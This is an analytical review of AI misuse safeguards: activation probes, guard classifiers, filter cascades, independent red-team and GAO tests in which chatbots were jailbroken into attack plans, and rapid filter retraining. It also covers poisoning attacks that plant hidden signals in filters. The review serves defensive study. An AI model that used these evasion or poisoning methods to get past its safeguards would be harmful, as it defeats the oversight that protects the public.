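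It is also hard to find out what the probe misses. Suppose one exchange in a million is harmful and the probe misses 2% of those. It then misses 20 harmful exchanges in every billion. If the company ran its better classifier on a random million exchanges that the probe had cleared, the sample would have only about a 2% chance of including even one of them. The company has to rely on red-teamers, or on investigations that start from a suspicious account, to find them.

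### Long inputs and real machines

In the same month, Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, using only the request. In its cascade, the probe passes requests with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. The cascade still misses harmful requests that the probe scores low.

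Google's team found that a linear probe that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long inputs, a weakness that tests on short inputs would not reveal. Averaging dilutes the attack, because 200 harmful tokens in an input of 900,000 are only about 0.02% of the tokens being averaged. A more elaborate probe, which took the highest score over any stretch of ten tokens, missed 3%.

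Anthropic's smoothing covers only short stretches, so it should avoid most of the dilution. But it may raise more false alarms on longer texts, because they offer more chances for one. When Kramár and colleagues gave a linear probe a similar running average, it missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless inputs. Anthropic truncated the exchanges in its comparison of probes at 20,000 tokens, so that test does not measure how its own probe performs on much longer ones.

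Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can influence what a model writes more easily than its internal activations. In Google's tests, however, the company's chosen probe missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had disguised, while Flash, reading the text, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Cybersecurity is harder for any filter, since a request to break into a system can look much like a request to test one, so both companies' findings may be right.

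The newest evidence, also from cybersecurity, comes from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), which describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters. Unlike a plain linear probe, it carries a summary of the conversation forward from token to token. To train it, the researchers split agents' work sessions into chunks, such as a request or an action, and had a language model label over a million chunks.

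Researchers set the thresholds of several filters to flag no more than 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On a separate test set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. With the limit lowered to 1%, the probe caught 65.0% and Kimi K3 caught 27.7%. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On single requests outside a long session, the text classifiers did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

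The validation sessions were deliberately difficult. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, the probe flagged 0.56% at the looser setting and 0.09% at the stricter one. These rates are per session, and a session can be a million tokens long, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, which is per query.

Alfano and colleagues also measured a probe's effect on a working server. Counting operations can mislead here, because a probe that needs almost no arithmetic can still need hardware and time. Their system holds each token back until the probe has scored it. With 64 users and the probe sharing the main model's four graphics chips, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth chip reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per chip was then about 20% lower than without the probe. A large operator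 could perhaps reduce that loss by sharing one scoring chip among several copies of the model.

### Options for companies that don't run the model

A business that uses a closed model through a cloud service cannot read the model's activations, so it depends on whatever probes the developer runs. A business that hosts an open-weight model can attach its own probes. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software for doing this inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The operator chooses whether the probe must clear each token before the model generates the next one or runs alongside the model without delaying the answer. The operator also chooses whether to block the text or let it pass when a probe takes too long.

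An operator using the software still has to train a probe for its own model and policy, and retrain it when either changes. Reflection AI's probe, for example, works only on Beam and enforces one fixed cybersecurity policy.

It is less clear how much information a business loses without the original activations. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors trained on the activations a model produced while answering with monitors trained on those it produced when processing a reworded or reformatted copy of the same conversation. Each monitor was scored by the probability that it would rank a random positive case above a random negative one. Using the original activations raised this probability by at most 0.014 over the best alternative.

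The monitors were detecting whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed the model's answer, not whether a user wanted a weapon, and the copies always went through the same model. But if the finding carries over to misuse, the main advantage of a probe is that it reuses computation the model has already done. An outside business could recover much of the accuracy by running the conversation through its own model, but it would have to pay for that model to read every token.

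The cheaper choice is a very small text classifier. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters, which the company Fastino Labs released in May. Most guard models are built like chatbots and generate their verdict one token at a time. GLiGuard is an encoder, a model that processes the whole text at once, and it scores every label in a single pass. The operator lists the labels to check in the input, choosing from those the model supports, such as 14 categories of harm and 11 types of jailbreak.

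| Guard model | Parameters | Average F1, requests | Average F1, answers | Time to check 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 | 32 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 | not measured |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 | 428 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 | 138 ms |

Accuracy this close is impressive for a model 27 times smaller than Qwen3Guard, although the researchers chose the rule for combining GLiGuard's scores based on average performance on these same test sets. The difference in speed is probably smaller in practice, because they ran the larger models with a general-purpose software library rather than one designed for serving many users. A four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard processed about 2.3 texts a second whether it received one or 16 at a time, which suggests that the test made poor use of the chip.

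The averages also obscure GLiGuard's weakness on harmless questions that look harmful. On XSTest, a collection built around such questions, GLiGuard scored 74.3 and WildGuard 94.7. Zaratiana and colleagues examined some of the errors and found that single words often triggered them. GLiGuard classified a question about whether to "charge people for a newsletter" as non-violent crime, apparently because of the word "charge". It also missed some harmful requests set in elaborate fiction, and others that were harmful only in light of earlier messages, which are not part of its input. The tests did not include persistent attackers or the expert biology that Anthropic's filters target.

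These faults matter less if GLiGuard only decides what a better guard should read. At the speeds in the table, a cascade that escalated 10% of traffic from GLiGuard to Qwen3Guard would take an average of

$$32 + 0.10 \times 428 \approx 75 \text{ milliseconds}$$

per text, about 17% of the time needed to run Qwen3Guard on everything. The 10% is borrowed from Anthropic's cascade, however, and GLiGuard might need a much higher figure. Zaratiana and colleagues tested it at one fixed threshold, suited to giving a final verdict. A business that wanted it as a first stage would have to lower the threshold until it escalated nearly all known attacks, and then measure how much ordinary traffic came with them.

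## What independent testers found when they attacked deployed systems

Developers wrote or paid for most of the attacks used to measure these catch rates. Independent testers usually attack the whole service, so their results measure the combined effect of refusal training and filters. They can rarely tell which layer stopped an attack, but they can compare different companies' services.

### Hours of expert effort

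The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also includes the times Davies reported for jailbreaking two models. An expert red-teamer took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and seven hours, about 40 times as long, in the second. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas.

The two times measure somewhat different work, because only the second system required the tester to develop a new attack. On the first, the tester found and applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time its inventor spent on it.

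The Institute has jailbroken every system it has tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Anthropic had found that two strategies used by its own red-teamers made Claude's answers much less accurate, but the Institute's attacks seem to avoid most of that loss of accuracy.

Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, also compared companies, as the last row of this table shows.

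| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| One model, other harms and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |

The middle row is the most informative about filters because both times come from the same model, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the gap. But the developer's extra work on biological misuse may have included refusal training as well as filters. The UK AI Security Institute also notes that categories with few legitimate uses are easier to defend. Coverage can be uneven even within a category, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

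Davies's view that general ability contributes little to robustness is based on data from a public attack competition that the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. A model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). A more capable main model can even help an attacker if it understands a language or code that a weaker filter does not.

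### How much weight the factor of 40 can bear

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That description is generous, because the figure compares only two systems, and the Institute doesn't name them or say whether they came from the same company. Recent models from different companies can differ tenfold, so some of the improvement may be a difference between companies.

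Luck matters too. Suppose each time comes from a single search, and the tester is equally likely to succeed in any minute of it. If two systems are equally robust, the chance that the second search takes at least $k$ times as long as the first is

$$P(T_2 \geq kT_1) = \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

For $k = 42$, the ratio of seven hours to 10 minutes, the chance is about 2.3%. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Under the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. For the tenfold gap between companies, the chance is 9%, and it would be higher if Davies chose the most and least robust of several models. Real searches do not follow this formula exactly, especially when a tester starts with a known attack, but two measurements are too few to establish a trend.

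### Newer tests

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May carried by The Star, describes how the UK AI Security Institute's red team later got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. If that time is comparable with the earlier ones, hacking had become much better defended than the categories that had taken 10 minutes. In February 2026, the Institute had also announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

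In July, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that covered the model's hacking ability but not its safeguards.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical test conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. The results show that differences between companies persisted into mid-2026, though they don't prove that the last two models are unbreakable.

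Now that attackers can automate part of the work, a price in dollars measures an attack's difficulty better than hours do. An attack that needs one hour of a person's attention and $10,000 of computing would look easy if measured only in hours. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use in production, so the weaker companies would not have to invent anything to meet it.

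### The GAO's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested chatbots without telling their developers. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine malicious uses of AI. The GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released on 18 November 2026, describes what happened when auditors asked for help with a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

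The GAO chose these scenarios after discussions with experts. It then randomly assigned each of the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026 (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) to a scenario. It labeled the chatbots by letter in the published results, so readers cannot tell which one did what. The auditors ran the test once on each chatbot, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

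All four produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Two of the plans were for bombings, one was for a drone attack on the grid, and one was for a firearms attack on the grid. Every plan included a method and a specific target, and three also included a suggested time. The GAO acknowledges that none of the information was new, but says the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

Each chatbot at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. The auditors got past these safeguards with common techniques. The GAO's table combines the three responses in one row, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot suspended an account.

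The GAO worked out with experts which parts of the plans it could check safely, then used research, surveillance and interviews to assess them. The people it consulted included a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department. Kevin Walsh, the GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that experts had confirmed the explosives would detonate and the attack on the grid would have an effect. Their judgement is good evidence that the plans were sound, but weaker evidence that someone without training could carry them out.

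One company reviewed more than 300 of the auditors' prompts. By its count, a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third got answers that steered the user towards something less harmful. These categories cover nearly all the prompts, yet the auditors still obtained an attack plan. The rounded figures may leave out a few harmful answers, or answers that looked harmless one at a time may have added up to a plan, a problem Glukhov and colleagues described for filters that check one text at a time. In either case, a company can handle nearly every prompt well and still fail to stop a user from getting an attack plan.

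ABC News reports that all four companies told the GAO they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and have made improvements since the spring. Anthropic told the GAO that it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". Anthropic also disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop.

The auditors tested each chatbot only once, on one scenario, so comparisons between chatbots are weak. A difference could come from the scenario or from luck. The finding that all four failed doesn't depend on comparing them, but it doesn't show that the auditors would succeed every time. If their chance of success on each chatbot were 47%, they would still succeed on all four about 5% of the time, though a real attacker with the same chance could try again after failing.

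The GAO's test probably measured refusal training and general moderation more than the strongest run-time filters. Companies had aimed those filters mainly at biological, chemical and cyber misuse, which largely excludes conventional bombs and gunfire at a substation. In that respect, the result fits the Institute's finding that the same model can be much easier to break outside its best-defended field.

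An earlier test also covered ordinary violence. In November and December 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as users planning school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time. Perplexity did so in every response and Meta AI in 97%. The chatbots discouraged violence in 12% of cases on average, but Claude did so in 76%. The test seems to have set a lower bar for assistance than the GAO's, since one reported example was ChatGPT supplying campus maps, which are easy to find elsewhere.

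### What hours-to-break leaves out

The time an attack takes depends on all of a service's defenses together. If a company improves its filter but weakens its refusal training in the same release, the time might not change. To measure the filter's contribution, testers would have to attack the same model with and without it, as Anthropic did in its own experiments. An independent tester could do this only if the company agreed to switch the filter off.

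The time also depends on who is attacking. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A system that took seven hours to break in both 2025 and 2026 may therefore have improved considerably.

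Testers also measure time to different endpoints. The GAO's 12-hour limit covers producing a finished plan for one attack, while the Institute's seven hours end with a method that works on many requests. The difference in hours is therefore not evidence that the chatbots in the GAO's test were harder to break.

The published time for an attack may also be out of date, because testers help developers fix the vulnerabilities they find. The UK AI Security Institute says its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities and led to fixes. After a fix, the next attack could take much longer, or the tester could find a closely related weakness within minutes.

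The step from a jailbreak to real harm is the hardest to measure. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since it doesn't show whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. A better test compares how people do on a task with and without AI. In one such study, the Institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 54% of the AI group did. Someone who can write a feasible protocol may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory.

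ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports that users in Yemen tried to build missiles with a company's model and failed. The shooting plans were less technical and had more in common with the GAO's scenarios than with the Institute's biology tests, so a long attack time in biology gives little reassurance about shootings.

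### Does a higher cost deter misuse?

One view is that a defence can be useful even if it can be broken. Many people who might ask a chatbot for help with an attack lack the skill or patience to spend hours breaking its safeguards. Delaying more determined attackers can also help. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious actors being able to use it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for example by strengthening rules or using the same capability for defence.

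The opposing view is that only one attacker has to pay the full cost. If an attack takes $H$ hours to develop and $h$ hours to apply, and $n$ people share it, the average effort per person is

$$\frac{H}{n} + h.$$

If $H$ is seven hours and $h$ is 10 minutes, roughly the Institute's two times, one person working alone needs seven hours and 10 minutes. If 100 people share the method, the average falls to about 14 minutes per person. The GAO's auditors didn't need a new method, because common techniques worked on all four chatbots. The case for deterrence is therefore strongest when methods remain secret, or when people would give up after a refusal without looking for a method.

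An attacker can also switch to a less protected model. FAR.AI's results suggest that someone who failed to break Fable 5 could have broken Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. A less capable model might give that person worse help, so strong filters on the best models still delay attackers somewhat. But the UK AI Security Institute cites estimates from 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by only four to eight months. Anyone can run an open-weight model without filters, so once one has the dangerous capability, the filters on closed models no longer delay anyone willing to use it.

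On a closed service, however, sharing an attack makes it easier for the company to discover. Suppose 20 people a day start using a shared method that took seven hours to develop. If the company blocks it after five days, 100 people will have used it, at an average of 14 minutes of effort each. If the company blocks it after half a day, only 10 people will have used it, at an average of 52 minutes each. The faster repair nearly quadruples the effort per person and prevents 90 people from using the method, even though the original attack was no harder to find.

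## Retraining a filter for harms it has not seen

To block a shared jailbreak within half a day, an operator usually has to change the filter. The operator can ban the exact wording of the attack, but a slightly reworded version would get past the ban. Stopping such variants normally requires retraining the filter on examples it missed. How hard the retraining is depends on what was new about the threat.

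### New disguises and new harms

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) distinguishes novelty of form from novelty of content. A request for explosives rewritten in classical Chinese is new in form, because the harm is familiar but the text looks nothing like the filter's training data. A request for betting strategies in ordinary wording is new in content if nobody has trained the filter to treat help with gambling as harmful. A bank that uses the filter may be the first to notice that such requests get through.

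Accuracy can drop sharply when harmful requests take a new form. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on prompts from public collections and on 145 new prompts, many of which put a harmful request in a professional setting. The best model on the public prompts, a version of Qwen3Guard, fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8% on the new ones. Part of that gap probably comes from the choice of prompts. In one new prompt, a self-described vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, and without more context there is little reason to flag that request. The public set also contained many harmless conversations, while 135 of the 145 new prompts were supposed to be blocked, so a permissive filter scores much lower on the new set.

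A filter can sometimes recognize harmful requests on topics missing from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small filter trained without four randomly chosen topics. Its accuracy dropped notably only on copyright violations, to 62.2%. One likely reason is that requests to hurt people resemble each other whatever the topic, while copyright depends on rules that a request's wording doesn't reveal.

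Recognising that a harm is new is harder for a filter. *ProGuard* (2025) reports a test in which researchers removed half the categories from a guard model's list and asked the model whether unsafe content belonged to one of the remaining categories. Most models struggled, so an operator can't rely on a filter's output to find out when the filter needs an update.

### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) proposed updating filters quickly as an alternative to building one that resists every attack from the start. Attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of their release. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, asked how much a defender could learn from a single successful attack.

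One study used six known attack methods and gave the defender one example of each. A language model summarised how each example worked and wrote imitations that asked for other harmful things, making 1,000 attempts per method. The researchers fine-tuned the guard model Llama Guard 2 on these imitations together with harmless requests, and reset its threshold so that it refused no more often than before. The attacks' success rate fell by 99.6% for the six methods and by 93.6% for altered versions that the defender had not seen.

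Adding the imitations to the fine-tuning data cut the success rate across both groups of attacks to 1.3%, compared with about 12% after fine-tuning on the original examples alone. Patterns of banned text, which a language model wrote and refined, also worked well on the original attacks but noticeably worse on the altered ones.

In the experiment, the defender already has a successful attack to work from. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a real developer would have to find the attack before malicious users exploited it. They also say that fast updates suit harms that take many exchanges but may not be enough where a single answer can do substantial damage.

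In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a filter goes out of date without updates. They put together 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while the detector that was never retrained missed about 4%. Weekly retraining with correct labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own verdicts.

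Self-training works only while attacks change slowly enough for last week's detector to recognise most of this week's. Real attacks may change faster than those in the data, where about 3,000 of the jailbreaks reuse one of 76 templates with different harmful questions. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. They accept that a wholly new attack would defeat self-training, because the detector would label it harmless and then learn from that mistake.

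For those cases, the researchers built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt does. When the model gives a harmful answer, the monitor removes the harmful question from the prompt, inserts ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. The monitor found some attacks that the retrained detector missed. But it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of about 1%, so they suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to retrain the filter automatically.

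### Updates triggered by unusual requests

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to make the filter itself detect new attacks and learn from them. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator with a customer-service chatbot. They gave 100 plainly harmful prompts to an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, which blocked 72% of them. When they disguised the same prompts in three ways that its training had not covered, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

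AdaptiveGuard is a much smaller filter, with 137 million parameters. It averages its activations over a prompt into a list of numbers, $f(x)$, and compares this list with the average lists for the safe and unsafe prompts in its training data:

$$d(x) = \min_{c\,\in\,\{\text{safe, unsafe}\}} \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the activations normally vary, so a deviation counts for more where the training prompts differ little. If $d(x)$ is larger than for 99% of the training prompts, the filter treats the prompt as an anomaly and updates itself. The update uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes only a small set of added parameters.

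The detector recognised about 95% of 1,050 prompts disguised in ten ways. The filter then typically needed two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best performance against a new disguise. After learning all ten in sequence, it blocked every attack the researchers had held back for testing.

That test was easier than live use, because every prompt in the updates was an attack that the detector had correctly identified. The reported precision implies that the detector also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If a service received a million requests a day and 100 of them used a new disguise, the detector would flag about 95 of those attacks along with about 35,000 harmless requests. Someone would have to separate the two groups before the filter could safely be retrained on them.

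The updates also contained no harmless prompts, so the easiest way for the filter to fit them was to flag more of everything. Yang and colleagues checked for this with 640 harmful and 314 harmless ordinary prompts, on which a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 80.3. When they updated all the filter's parameters instead of using LoRA, it blocked every new attack but scored 80.0, as would be expected if it flagged almost everything. With LoRA it scored about 85, so it kept some ability to recognise harmless requests, but this is only a small improvement over flagging everything.

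### Sangfor's update pipeline

Ming and colleagues describe Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), a system that adds harmless examples to every update of a guard model. Since April 2026, SESG has been the main way that Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, updates the 1.7-billion-parameter guard model it provides to businesses.

A round starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm a threat. They learn about new jailbreaks from customer feedback, internal red-teaming, research papers and online forums, and about new harms mainly from customers. Software also searches live traffic for harms that nobody has named yet. It compares the meaning of each conversation with that of the ten nearest training examples, groups the conversations that differ most from those examples, and passes a group to the staff once it contains at least 30 conversations. The staff then write a description of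 the threat and attach at least 30 examples. Under the description for gambling, a text is harmful if it advances gambling, but not if it merely mentions it.

Language models use this material to write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new harm, the models imitate the staff's examples and write harmless texts on the same subject, such as a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. The filter can't tell the two halves apart by topic, so it has to learn the boundary between harmful and harmless texts. For a new disguise, such as classical Chinese, the models work out rules for producing it and apply them to both harmful and harmless requests. This teaches the filter that the disguise is not dangerous in itself. Another part of the system checks the labels and sends faulty examples back.

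The next step, rebalancing, concentrates the training set on the current filter's mistakes. The filter classifies each example eight times, and the system counts the example as hard if the filter is ever wrong or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less. The system keeps every hard example and adds easy ones, up to half the number of hard examples on the side the filter handles better and a quarter on the other.

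On gambling, for instance, the old filter caught 42.6% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones, so most of the hard examples were harmful. If there were 1,000 hard harmful examples and 300 hard harmless ones, the system would keep 1,250 harmful and 450 harmless examples in total. In the gambling round, it kept 2,740 of the 4,000 examples, and the retrained filter had an F1 score of 98.6. Training on all 4,000 gave 97.3, and training on the hard examples alone gave 90.1. In a round on role-play attacks, filters trained on the rebalanced set and the full set did equally well. Rebalancing therefore mainly reduces the amount of training data, and including easy examples keeps the smaller set from hurting accuracy.

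Sangfor then trains a new filter from the original base model, using everything it has kept from all rounds. To pass the release test, the filter needs an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat and must not lose more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates fresh data. If it fails in any other way, the filter gets an extra stage of reinforcement learning that penalises missed harm more than false positives. After two failures, the staff take over.

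A round takes about 16 hours: about two of staff time, five to generate the data, three to check and rebalance it, and six for training. The extra stage adds eight hours, and two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed it. Doing the same work by hand took the staff 40 to 90 hours per threat.

| Threat | What was new | F1 before any update | F1 after its own round | AdaptiveGuard's F1 |
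|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | Form | 72.68 | 96.65 | 93.59 |
| Role-play | Form | 84.13 | 98.44 | 94.49 |
| Mathematical symbols | Form | 57.95 | 97.00 | 92.52 |
| False claims about territory | Content | 21.56 | 98.98 | 18.80 |
| Dangerous safety advice | Content | 60.96 | 99.21 | 70.05 |
| Help with gambling | Content | 52.42 | 98.61 | 86.35 |

AdaptiveGuard did fairly well on the three disguises but scored only 18.80 on false claims about territory, which means it caught roughly one in ten. One of these claims appears in a question about whether hot pot restaurants in Chongqing have switched to Korean chilli paste, given that the city belongs to South Korea. The question is ordinary apart from its false premise. AdaptiveGuard's detector did not flag such texts as unusual, so it never triggered an update. The same happened with dangerous safety advice, such as telling people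 to switch on an extractor fan during a gas leak.

The detector can detect some novel content, as it did with the gambling requests. But even for the four threats it detected, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. Ming and colleagues still gave AdaptiveGuard the full set of Sangfor's training examples for those threats, so the table probably overstates its performance.

Sangfor's filter also improved on outside attacks. The final version scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on three sets of attacks that the team reproduced from published research. These sets contain only harmful cases, so they don't test whether the filter also became too strict. The team repeated all six rounds with three other base models, and each model's score on the territorial claims rose from below 21 to above 98.

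But retraining the filter on one threat did little to help it catch the next. After five rounds on other threats, its score on requests disguised as mathematics had risen only from 57.95 to 68.67, and it reached 97.00 only after a round on those requests. Sangfor has made it much quicker to repair a known gap, but someone still has to find each new one.

The pipeline will also train a filter to block whatever its operator defines as harmful. Sangfor's ten categories follow the content rules of the place where the filter runs, and include subversion of state power and damage to the country's reputation. The same process could train a filter to block political speech as quickly as it trains one to block betting advice.

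### Does this keep pace with new threats?

Between April and June 2026, staff confirmed 15 threats that needed a filter update, and the system handled 14 of them without further help. Staff had managed three or four a month by hand. Ming and colleagues conclude that the filter now updates "at the pace threats surface". That claim is broader than the evidence supports, because the 15 threats exclude any that nobody noticed, and Sangfor counts a threat as closed when the filter passes its own test, which doesn't show that attackers have stopped succeeding.

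The 16 to 24 hours start when the staff confirm a threat, so they leave out the time it takes to notice the threat and collect 30 examples. They also leave out the release review that follows training. If $n$ people a day use a new jailbreak, the number of uses before the repair takes effect is

$$n\,(T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{retrain}} + T_{\text{review}}).$$

Suppose 20 people a day use it and the review takes two days. If the company needs two weeks to notice the problem, cutting retraining from 65 hours to 20 (the midpoints of Sangfor's two ranges) reduces the total from about 374 uses to 337, or 10%. The same improvement helps proportionally more if the company notices within a day, reducing the total from about 114 to 77, or 33%.

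Automatic searches can shorten the wait but not eliminate it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that looks for newly published jailbreak data at an interval the operator chooses, such as every week or month. This search can't find an attack until someone has published it. Sangfor's search of live traffic can find unpublished threats, but only after at least 30 similar conversations.

The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges. Ming and colleagues say this fits their customers' traffic, which is overwhelmingly single exchanges, but it would be a serious gap for a company worried about cyberattacks or other misuse spread over many exchanges.

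The system resolved every threat except an attack in a language with little training text. The language models that write the training examples are weak in such languages, so they produced poor examples, and the filter failed the release test twice before the staff took over. Filters are already less accurate in these languages in several tests, and automatic updates could widen that gap by improving the filter faster in Chinese and English.

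The test results come from Sangfor's own traffic, except for the three reproduced sets of attacks. The company built its tests partly from cases the deployed filter had got wrong, which lowers the scores before each update and makes the improvement look larger. Some tests are also small. The one for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful and 56 harmless cases, and its score of 99.21 means the filter missed two harmful cases and had no false positives. With so few harmless cases, the true false-positive rate on similar texts could still be about 5%.

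The updated filter flagged 1.5% of harmless cases on gambling, where the test is larger. Many of the harmless cases were deliberately close to the boundary, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower. But Ming and colleagues do not report that rate, which the operator of a large service would need before releasing an update.

### Poisoned training data

Ming and colleagues have people confirm threats because this makes it harder to poison the training data with examples that teach the filter something false. Sangfor could save time by letting the system confirm threats itself, but any filter that learns from attacks is exposed to poisoning, since attackers write part of its training data.

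*Rapid Poison* (2026) tests this risk on Peng and colleagues' method, which, according to the paper, Anthropic also uses in its safeguards. The attacker could influence only the examples of jailbreaks, not the labels or the harmless examples. Even so, tainting 1% of the training data could make the filter flag up to 100% of harmless requests that had a feature the attacker chose, such as a particular subject. In another version of the attack, the filter missed up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained a hidden signal, including kinds of jailbreak the defender had trained it to catch.

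False positives could do damage without helping anyone get a dangerous answer. For example, someone who wanted to make a chatbot useless to virologists might try to train its filter to treat ordinary virology as an attack. A company would probably notice a sudden rise in refusals on one subject, especially if it first ran the new filter in a shadow deployment. A hidden signal would be harder to find, because the filter would behave normally on every test that did not contain it.

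Human review reduces the risk but may not remove it. Sangfor's staff check the 30 or so examples at the start of a round, while software checks the thousands that language models write from them. Piet and colleagues tested weekly self-training with no human check after the first month. They found no harm from it, but their data contained no attacker trying to mislead the detector.

### Forgetting, and separate filters for separate harms

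A fast update can also make the filter worse at detecting harms it already detects. When developers train a neural network only on new examples, the changes that help with those examples can overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a filter retrained to recognise gambling might become worse at recognising threats of violence.

Sangfor avoids most forgetting by retraining the base model on all the accumulated data each time. After six rounds, the filter still scored above 96 on every earlier threat. On six public benchmarks, the final version scored at most about two points below the original. If a round goes wrong, the company can discard the new filter and keep the old one. Every new threat requires a full training run, which takes six hours for a small model and would take longer for a larger one.

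*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, a filter split into parts so that developers can extend it without retraining everything. A router model reads each conversation and sends it to one or more of five specialist filters, which cover AI agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. If the router classifies a conversation as safe, it skips the specialists. To cover a new area, developers train a new specialist and leave the existing ones unchanged.

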